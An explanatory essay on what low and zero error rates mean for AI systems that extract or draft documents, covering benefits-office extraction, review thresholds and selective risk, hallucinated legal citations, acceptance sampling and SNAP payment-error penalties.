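# Low error rates and zero errors in deployed AI systems: what a rate claim means, when people must review, and how output comes to be trusted

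## What an error rate says and what zero would mean

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) both to read documents and to write them. A bank's system may copy the total and due date of an invoice into the accounts, and a clinic's may draft a letter from a doctor's notes. These systems make mistakes, which are usually measured by the error rate. This is the number of errors divided by the number of units checked, where a unit can be one field on a form, a whole document or a decision. A sustained error rate is one that stays below a stated limit over time, while the model, the documents and the users change. Even a very low sustained rate is different from no errors, and the difference matters to anyone deciding which outputs a person should check and which can go straight into use.

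### From the page to the record

Public benefits offices are a good example of this, because they handle a lot of paperwork and a mistake can cost a household its income. *Document extraction to accelerate application processing* (2025) describes a prototype built for such offices by the Public Benefits Studio, a team in the US General Services Administration (GSA). An applicant's document arrives as a PDF or a phone photo, sometimes of a crumpled page. The software identifies the type of form, such as a W-2 (the US statement of yearly wages) or a DD214 (military discharge papers), then reads the text and extracts the key fields. A staff member sees those fields next to the image, corrects them if necessary and exports the result to the agency's own system.

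In the prototype, a person can check every document. An office with more paper than staff will want to accept some outputs unseen and send only the rest to people. A review trigger is any rule that sends an output to a person before it is used. According to *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press, 2026), Michigan's health and human services department uses character recognition to enter pay stubs and similar papers, which people then verify, and has added an AI tool that reads whole cases for likely mistakes before money is paid out.

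Once a wage figure is in the record, a caseworker calculates a payment from it, and an auditor or another agency may use it a year later. These people are downstream users, who rely on the output but neither produced it nor had the job of checking it. Drafted text also reaches downstream users. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court.

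### Three claims that sound alike

"Testers found no errors", "the error rate is below 0.1%" and "errors cannot occur" are quite different claims, though they can all pass for the same assurance in a sales meeting.

A result of zero errors applies only to the test that produced it. In the GSA prototype, the code that sorts forms by type reached 100% accuracy in test scenarios, and its final results were 100% for one kind of tax form and 99% for W-2s. These figures are hard to interpret because GSA's Public Benefits Studio does not say how many documents it tested. If the true error rate were 0.1%, a test on 100 documents would still find no errors about nine times in ten (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that an error-free test of any size leaves some error rate above zero possible.

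A claim that the error rate is below 0.1% also covers future documents, and it allows for errors in them. If the rate is exactly 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 63% in 1,000 outputs and above 99.99% in 10,000. An office that processes millions of fields should therefore read such a claim as a forecast of how many errors it may have to accept. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the model or the tools around it change.

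The claim that errors cannot occur comes from safety engineering, where people have thought hard about when it is justified. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the shutdown systems of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain as its example. The main system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability no worse than one in a thousand demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have been possible to claim that its design had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". If it is perfect, it will never fail from a design fault however long it runs, whereas they assume that a merely reliable system will eventually fail.

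A short formula makes the contrast exact. Let p be the probability that a piece of software has no faults, and let q be its chance of failing on any one use if it does have faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of getting through n independent uses without a failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If engineers have good grounds to be 99% sure that the software is free of faults, the chance of never seeing a failure stays at 99% or more, no matter how much the software is used. With a rate claim alone, p is zero, and the chance of never seeing a failure approaches zero as use grows.

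Designers of AI systems that handle documents can rule out a few narrow kinds of error in this strong sense. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and a method called constrained decoding blocks any piece that would break a required format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested the method on five small models. Without it, their output fit the required format between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time, and with it, all five reached 100%. The method guarantees only the format, so it can ensure that a date-of-birth field holds a date, but the date may be the wrong one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared 21 models and found that every one produced well-formed output more than 84% of the time, while none got more than 80.4% of the values right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the constraint did not improve correctness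 in models that already produced the correct format.

### One million applications

If a benefits office receives one million applications a year, each with 40 fields, its AI system has to read 40 million fields. At an error rate of 0.5% per field, the system gets 199 fields in 200 right, but the office should still expect 200,000 wrong ones a year.

An error rate and an error count measure different things, so neither can replace the other. If the office halves its error rate but takes on twice as many applications, the number of wrong fields stays the same. It is also a mistake to quote a count without the total needed to calculate a rate. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan's case-reading tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Readers would need the total value of the benefits under review to turn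 that sum into a rate.

The same output can have an error rate of 0.5% per field and 18% per application. If errors were independent, an application with 40 fields would be free of them with probability 0.995^40, or about 82%. The other 18%, some 182,000 applications, would have at least one wrong field.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A blurred photograph can spoil every field on the page. This clustering leaves the expected 200,000 wrong fields as it was, because each field adds its own 0.005 to the expected total whether or not its neighbours are wrong. (Clustering does make the actual total swing more widely from year to year.) What changes is the number of applications that the errors fall on:

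| How the 200,000 errors fall | Applications with an error | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one application | 200,000 | 20% |
| Independently | about 182,000 | about 18% |
| In groups of five | 40,000 | 4% |
| All 40 fields of an application at once | 5,000 | 0.5% |

If you know only the per-field rate, the share of affected applications could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%, a range too wide to be much help in planning.

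Tests on real systems show the same pattern. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on 100 synthetic documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on individual values, using a measure that penalises both missing and wrong ones, but got only 59 documents entirely right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% on values and got 61 documents entirely right, so which system is more accurate depends on whether one counts values or whole documents. These figures are a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary office, because the researchers picked documents that defeat most systems and their employer sells one of the products compared.

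The clustering is easy to see in one group of 12 documents, which averaged 34 values each. Astra scored 89.3% on those values. Two thirds of the documents were perfect, whereas only about 2% would have been if each value had been right or wrong independently at that rate. The mistakes were concentrated in a few documents. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with one of their test documents, an investment filing with several later amendments. A note near the front states that a certain type of amendment replaces the earlier tables in full. A reader who misses the note keeps using the old tables and can get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong.

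When documents differ in length, the error rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a 10-field form has one error and a 990-field filing has none. The error rate across all fields is 0.1%. Lonkar also describes a "document-first" average, which counts every document equally regardless of length and gives a rate of 5%. The share of documents with an error is 50%. All three figures are correct, so a rate is close to useless without its unit and method of averaging.

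### The tolerated rate and the review threshold

The highest error rate that an organisation will accept is its tolerated rate, written α in formulas. Sometimes a law sets this rate. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the main food aid programme in the United States. Under a recent law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Blake gives the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year as 10.62%.

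Many systems give each output a confidence score, meant to track how likely it is to be correct, and send outputs that score below a review threshold to a person. A threshold of 0.95 does not mean that 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong, because the scores may run too high or too low. The threshold is a setting on one system's scale, so an office that keeps its tolerated rate at 0.1% might need a threshold of 0.80 with one model and 0.99 with its replacement.

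Coverage and selective risk connect these numbers. Coverage is the share of outputs that the office accepts without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted outputs. Both terms are standard in research on systems that may decline to answer, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines them this way for language models. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if higher-scoring outputs are more often correct. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, aims to accept as many fields as possible while keeping selective risk at or below a limit, α. Finding the threshold that does this requires a calibration set, a collection of outputs whose correct answers are already known. If no threshold meets the limit, people have to review everything.

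Gurram tried this on 13,859 fields that a Claude model had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The material was hard, and only 49% of the fields were right. With a tolerated error rate of 10%, the best practical method accepted about 32% of the fields, and on average 9.6% of those were wrong. So a system that gets half the fields wrong could still supply about a third of the data with roughly one error in ten, but the other two thirds would have to go to people.

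Suppose the benefits office accepts 90% of its fields without review, and the selective risk is 0.1%. Then 36,000 errors enter the record among the 36 million accepted fields. The other 164,000 errors are among the 4 million fields that go to staff, and how many of those remain depends on how well the staff check.

None of these figures accounts for how much harm an error does. A misspelt street name and a monthly income with an extra zero each count as one wrong field. A critical error is one with consequences serious enough that the organisation counts errors of its kind separately, because an average can hide how often they happen. Suppose 39 of the 40 fields on every application were always right and the income field was wrong one time in five. The error rate per field would still be 0.5%, and 200,000 households a year would have the wrong income on file. Lonkar proves in general that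 a system can have the better weighted average but be worse on the measure that matters most, and argues that critical errors need their own limits, which good results elsewhere cannot offset.

### Where people disagree

People hold three main views on what to do about the errors that remain. The first is that certain kinds of error must never occur, and that an organisation should redesign the work, or keep AI out of it, until those errors can't happen. The second is that a low error rate is acceptable when the organisation has chosen it openly and the benefits outweigh the harm, as people already accept some mistakes from human clerks. The third is that the system should handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. An office can combine these views, for example by forbidding wrong payments to the dead, tolerating misspelt street names and having people review unclear incomes.

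People who hold these views disagree on five questions. The first is what counts as an error and who does the counting, which must be settled before anyone can forbid errors or measure their rate. The second is whether anyone can show that the rate is low and keep it there, since tolerating a low rate makes sense only if they can. The third is whether the system can tell which of its outputs are likely to be wrong, and the fourth is whether reviewers catch the errors put in front of them. Review of doubtful cases works only if both are true. The fifth is what happens to an output after the office passes it on. If the next caseworker notices a wrong income, a phone call can fix it, but if three other agencies have already copied it, a family may need months to get it corrected.

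## The case for allowing no errors of certain kinds

Suppose a benefits office reads 40 million fields in a year and gets ten wrong, an error rate of 0.000025%. If one of those errors marks a living woman as dead, her payments stop and she may lose her home, and the accuracy of the other fields doesn't help her. An average lets good results for some people offset harm to others, and she never agreed to have her harm offset in this way.

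Some harms are also permanent. The office can repay missed benefits, but it can't undo an eviction, and a hospital can't undo a fatal dose that its software misread from a chart. A correction may come too late for errors like these, although people who defend a low error rate often assume that someone will find and fix the remaining mistakes.

A stated tolerance can also change how people work, because a limit meant as a maximum can become a target. For example, if a manager's limit is 0.5% and the measured error rate is 0.3%, the limit gives the manager no reason to spend money on reaching 0.1%. The manager could even save money by moving checkers elsewhere until the rate drifts back up.

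### Zero Defects

In the 1960s, American military buyers commonly used an "acceptable quality level", roughly the share of defective items they would tolerate. Philip Crosby, a quality manager at the Martin Company's missile plant in Florida, thought workers would take such a figure to mean, before they even started, that some bad work was fine. Martin started a programme called Zero Defects, in which workers pledged to do the job right the first time, and the US Defense Department encouraged other contractors to copy it. In *Quality Is Free* (1979), Crosby argued that most mistakes come from inattention, which he blamed on the belief that mistakes are inevitable.

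Crosby meant zero defects as a standard to work to, not a forecast that no defect would ever occur. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, the slogan's best-known critic, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop asking workers for zero defects, because most defects come from the system of production, which workers can't change. His criticism applies even more strongly to AI. A language model can't pledge to avoid errors, so an office that wants to eliminate a certain kind of error has to change the process that produces it.

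### One invented case is enough

Courts come closest to enforcing a standard of zero errors in AI output. Language models sometimes produce false but plausible statements, known as hallucinations, and in legal work these can include court decisions that never happened. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

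Lawyers also get into trouble over much smaller numbers of fictitious citations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the citations came from, but it removed them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. In *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, guestposter (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor in England cited one imaginary case and that two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered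 the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

The duty to verify applies to each citation, so a lawyer can't meet it by being right about most of them. Such a strict rule is justified because an invented precedent has no legal force, opponents and judges waste hours looking for it, and some judges have adopted fabricated cases in their own orders. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed one requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations aren't fabricated.

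Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. This count doesn't measure how often filings contain invented citations, because a case normally gets onto the list only if a court notices the problem and mentions it in a decision that Charlotin then finds. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* states that it doesn't cover all fake citations. It also doesn't record how many filings had no fake citations, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

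The trend is hard to interpret too. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

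Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, tried to measure an error rate across millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI arrived. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT, and citations invented by AI were very hard to distinguish from human mistakes at that scale.

At that 6% rate, a brief with 30 citations would have at least one defect about 84% of the time if defects were independent (1 − 0.94^30). A court that punished every defect would have to punish most lawyers who file such briefs. The strict rule is workable because judges apply it only to citations to authorities that don't exist, and overlook most misprinted page numbers.

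Zero tolerance is a rule for responding to errors that are found, whereas "zero errors" is a claim that none exist, which no amount of testing can establish. Courts could punish every invented citation they find while hundreds more go unnoticed. The rule might still reduce errors by making lawyers check more carefully, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. The number of such filings grew from year to year, despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless lawyers.

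Harsh penalties can also tempt people to hide mistakes. The judge in *Mata* partly dealt with this by punishing the cover-up. When challenged, the lawyers had stood by the cases they had cited and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge gave this conduct as a main reason for the fine.

### "Hallucination-free" research tools

After *Mata*, companies that sell legal research tools began to advertise something close to zero errors. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its tool used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then work from the text of real cases and rely less on its training.

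In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI legal research tools were free of hallucinations. They used 202 legal questions, registered in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to fail. They ran the test in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. GPT-4, a general-purpose model working without a database, hallucinated on 43%, a figure repeated in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to have helped a good deal, but the tools still hallucinated often.

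LexisNexis could still defend its slogan in a narrow sense, because the links did lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it answered with a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. If only invented cases counted as hallucinations, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be "hallucination-free".

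These results are now dated, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study seems to cover older versions of the products. But newer models haven't all been better. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

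More recent tests of legal work are stricter. On a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, a model passes a task only if its work meets every item on an expert's list of required facts, conclusions and citations. The best model in Harvey's initial results, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis later measured 14.2% for Claude Fable 5. In results that Vals AI published on 19 November 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5.0% and ranked 37th, so scores probably depend a lot on how the tester sets up the task. A model can fail by leaving something out, so the failure rates are not hallucination rates. But the results suggest that models still rarely produce legal work with nothing wrong or missing.

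### Errors that a simple check can rule out

Some narrow kinds of error can be eliminated by having ordinary software check every output against a fixed rule and hold back any output that breaks it. Such a program can be so short that engineers have good grounds to think it has no faults, like the simple backup system at Sizewell B.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
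| Look up each citation in a database of cases | A case that isn't in the database | The case doesn't support the point, or a later court overturned it |
| Add up the items on an invoice and compare the result with the total | A single misread amount | Two misreadings cancel out, or the supplier's name is wrong |
| Copy quotations straight from the source | Invented or altered wording | The quotation is out of context |

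The invoice check guarantees that no single misread number gets through. Suppose an invoice has items of $120, $80 and $50 and a total of $250. If the system misreads only one of these four numbers, the sum no longer matches the total and the software stops the invoice. But if it reads $120 as $130 and $80 as $70, the sum is still $250 and both errors get through.

The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, stresses that this only shows whether a case exists, and that someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. The software needs to compare names as well as numbers, because an invented case name can carry the volume and page number of a real decision. It will also flag some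 real cases that the database lacks. Checking those takes a lawyer a few minutes, which is reasonable if it means no invented case gets through. But these false flags distort statistics, and *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the checking database is.

An exact quotation can also misrepresent its source. In one Westlaw answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, the tool wrote that a court had recognised "participants' full intellectual property protection" in a virtual world. Those words appear in the opinion, but the court was describing what the defendant company had announced.

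Checking a brief for invented quotations may not catch false descriptions of the cases it cites. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that opponents in *Leiske v. Kidd* accused a Delaware lawyer of using fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day. That version dropped the quotation marks, so it would have passed a check for invented quotations, but it still described the cases falsely.

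Checking whether a case supports the claim attached to it is harder, and no fixed rule can settle it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, among other things. Software can attempt the judgement, but it has its own error rate. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of its flags that were correct, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that, in a run from the same project, the model caught all of the nonexistent cases but only 84.0%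 of the misrepresented ones.

### Why language models guess

Since checks miss some false statements, it would help if the model didn't produce them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it does, starting with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn, but others, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous, are arbitrary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from that text. The model can't have learned these, but it has learned to imitate text in which people state birthdays, so it produces a birthday anyway.

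For arbitrary facts and error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, N is a billion and each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. The model's error rate must then be at least 18.9% minus δ.

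The last term, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from the training text. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, and it equals the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the text. The proof counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that always abstains makes no errors. If 95% of the questions in the training text are followed by an answer and 5% by "I don't know", this model's δ is 95%. The bound then drops below zero and no longer requires any errors.

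Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Pretraining pushes a model towards hallucinating, because it rewards closely matching the training text, which keeps δ small. Even a model that never hallucinates might repeat false information. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier mathematical framework behind this bound treats anything the source documents could contain as a fact.

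Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and zero by abstaining.

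Abstaining reduces errors only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Magesh and colleagues found that Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of their questions, either declining to respond or citing no source. Nearly half of the remaining answers contained a hallucination.

### Stricter limits for critical data

No office can forbid every error, so it has to choose which ones matter most. Clinical trial data managers have long treated some variables as critical, such as the trial's main outcome and any serious harm to a patient, and held them to a stricter limit than the rest. Figures long quoted in the field allow at most 10 errors per 10,000 fields for critical variables and between 20 and 100 for others. Some organisations allow no errors in critical data.

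In the benefits office with a million applications a year, income could be the one critical field. A limit of 10 errors per 10,000 would allow 1,000 wrong incomes a year, and a limit of 50 per 10,000 on the other 39 fields would allow 195,000 lesser errors. Using these two limits is far better than using a single limit of 50 per 10,000 for all 40 fields, which would allow 200,000 errors, all of which could be wrong incomes.

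Even the stricter limit leaves 1,000 households with the wrong income on file. Someone who thinks no family should lose food benefits because of a misread payslip will want a different kind of rule, such as never cutting a payment until the household has confirmed the figure. The system would still misread some payslips, but a misreading alone could no longer cut anyone's benefits.

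## The case for tolerating a low error rate

People who would tolerate a low error rate argue that checking takes staff time and delays other work. Suppose a benefits office uses software to read payslips and never cuts a payment until the household has confirmed the figure. If the software reads most payslips correctly, most of the office's calls and letters will confirm figures that were already right, while other families wait for a decision. Supporters also point out that clerks make mistakes, so an office that rejects a system because it sometimes errs is choosing to accept its clerks' errors instead.

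Suppose the clerks get 1% of fields wrong and an AI system gets 0.5% wrong. On 40 million fields a year, that is 400,000 errors for the clerks and 200,000 for the system. If the office waits for a system that never errs, it accepts 200,000 extra errors each year. Those errors attract little attention because people are used to them, but a wrong income does the same damage to a family whether a clerk or the system entered it.

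This argument works only if the office knows how often its clerks err, and it may never have checked.

### How often people get it wrong

Some of the best error-rate figures come from clinical research, where a wrong number can spoil a trial. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pools error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. In record abstraction, someone reads a patient's chart and picks out the facts a study needs. In single entry, one person types the data from a structured form. In double entry, two people type the same form independently and a third settles any differences.

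| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Errors in 40 million fields |
|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | about 2.6 million |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 296,000 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 116,000 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 56,000 |

An AI system with an error rate of 0.5% would make far fewer errors than people abstracting charts and somewhat more than one typist with a clear form. Finding the monthly income on a crumpled payslip is probably harder than typing from a form and easier than reading a chart, so the office can't use either figure as its own clerks' error rate. To compare the clerks with the system, the office would have to give both the same documents and count errors the same way. Garza and colleagues note that differences in counting alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

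The pooled figures are also old, and most of the studies had no comparison group. Garza and colleagues suspect that the true rates were higher, because researchers with high error rates are less likely to publish them. Rates for abstraction ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%, and some of that spread probably reflects how well each team worked. In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, a team with training and quality control reduced its rate to between 1.04% and 2.57%. A vendor who compares an AI system with a badly run office is therefore using a low standard.

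People also often make mistakes when they have to judge a document rather than just copy from it. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that people deciding which medical studies to include in a review were wrong 10.76% of the time. It concludes that software with a similar error rate may be good enough.

### Acceptance sampling

Testing can't establish that a system makes no errors, but it can give good evidence about whether the error rate is above 2%. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method, called acceptance sampling, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s for buyers who had to accept or reject a batch of parts without inspecting every one. The buyer checks a random sample and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a preset number of defects.

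Suppose the benefits office groups its fields into batches of 10,000. Staff check 300 fields from each batch and accept the batch if at most three are wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a batch passes is the sum of the chances of finding zero, one, two or three errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) p^k (1 − p)^(300 − k), for k = 0 to 3

Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k fields out of 300. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors are 22.2%, 33.5%, 25.2% and 12.6%, so 93.5% of batches pass, compared with 14.9% at an error rate of 2%.

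The supplier risks having a good batch rejected, which happens 6.5% of the time at an error rate of 0.5%. The buyer risks accepting a bad batch, which happens 14.9% of the time at 2%. With a sample of 300, the office can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. If it accepted only batches whose samples had no errors, it would pass just 0.2% of batches with a 2% error rate but reject 78% of those with a 0.5% rate. Reducing both risks takes a larger sample, and a much larger one for very low error rates.

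Dodge and Romig also considered what should happen to a rejected batch. If staff check every field in it and correct what they find, the average error rate in the office's records is

p × P(pass) × (10,000 − 300)/10,000

The last factor is there because staff also correct the errors in the sample.

| True error rate | Batches that pass | Average error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 0.10% |
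| 0.5% | 93.5% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 64.7% | 0.63% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 0.29% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 0.06% |

The average error rate after review never rises much above 0.63%, however bad the system is, because staff end up checking almost every bad batch in full. The office can therefore promise a limit on that average without knowing how good its system is. This takes a lot of labour, since staff have to check 85% of the batches in full when the system's error rate is 2%. The calculation also assumes that staff catch every error they look at, but real reviewers miss some.

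The sample also has to be random. Checking all 40 fields on each of eight applications is quicker than opening 300 different files, but those 320 fields may reveal little more than whether eight photographs were blurred, because errors cluster within applications.

### A reasonable search

American courts punish lawyers for a single invented citation, but they accept that lawyers will miss some documents when searching for evidence. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents that bear on the case, and a large company may have millions of files to search. A lawyer can look up 30 citations in an afternoon, but nobody can read ten million emails carefully. The federal rules call for a reasonable search in proportion to the needs of the case, and one judge wrote in 2014 that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process".

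Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, explain how lawyers show that a search was good enough. The main measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. Recall is hard to measure directly because nobody knows how many relevant documents there are. Lawyers can estimate it with an elusion test, in which they take a random sample of the documents that the software discarded and count how many were relevant. Elusion is the error rate among documents that nobody was going to look at, so it is a kind of selective risk.

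A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a company has a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software keeps 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. Samples show that 55% of the kept documents are relevant, as are 5% of the discarded ones. That 5% is the elusion rate, and it amounts to 45,000 missed documents. The search found the other 55,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 55%.

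The estimate is also very rough when relevant documents are rare. Suppose about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find ten relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 from the discard pile. The elusion rate is about 0.67% and the estimated recall is 67%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a search is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. They want the two sides to agree on measures before the search starts, and they want the people who check the sample not to know at first how the software classified each document. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for this kind of search, so they have an interest in courts accepting it. But keyword search, the older method, could miss most of the relevant documents without its users knowing. In a 1985 experiment, experienced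 lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

### What a 6% error rate costs a state

The SNAP food aid programme tolerates some errors, and a great deal of money depends on the error rate. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) describes how officials measure that rate. Each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Reviewers recheck each file, interview the household and work out what it should have received, which takes about nine hours per case. Federal staff then re-review about a third of those cases.

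The payment error rate is the total of all overpayments and underpayments, divided by the total benefits paid. In the 2026 fiscal year, officials ignore monthly errors of $58 or less and count larger ones in full. They also leave out eligible families whom the state wrongly turned away, so a state could improve its rate by rejecting more of the difficult applications.

Reviewing a sample of households is the only affordable option. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that about 53,000 reviews cost roughly $92 million, or about $1,700 each. At that price, reviewing all 22.2 million households once would cost about $38 billion.

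Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under a law passed in 2025, a state's error rate will determine its share of the cost from October 2027:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that pays out $2 billion in SNAP benefits would owe nothing with an error rate of 5.99% and $100 million with a rate of 6%. According to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point would take Nebraska over the 6% threshold. The states with the highest error rates, 13.33% or more, get a temporary reprieve from paying.

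The samples are too small for such sharp cutoffs. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so the usual 95% range is more than four points wide, while the middle bands are only two points wide. A state with a true rate of 5.5% has about a one in three chance of measuring 6% or more and having to pay. A state with a true rate of 7% has an 18% chance of measuring below 6% and paying nothing. The first is again the supplier's risk and the second the buyer's, but Congress set the bands without allowing for either. An older SNAP penalty, still in force, does allow for sampling error. It applies only if the low end of a state's 95% range is more than 5% above the national rate two years running.

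The noise does weaken one objection to tolerated rates, that people stop improving once they are under the limit. A state that wants to be 95% sure of measuring below 6% needs a true rate of about 4.2%, so a state at 5.5% still has reason to improve. But Bauer and Schanzenbach doubt that this incentive works, because a state could make a real effort and still measure a higher rate by chance. They want Congress to repeal the cost shift.

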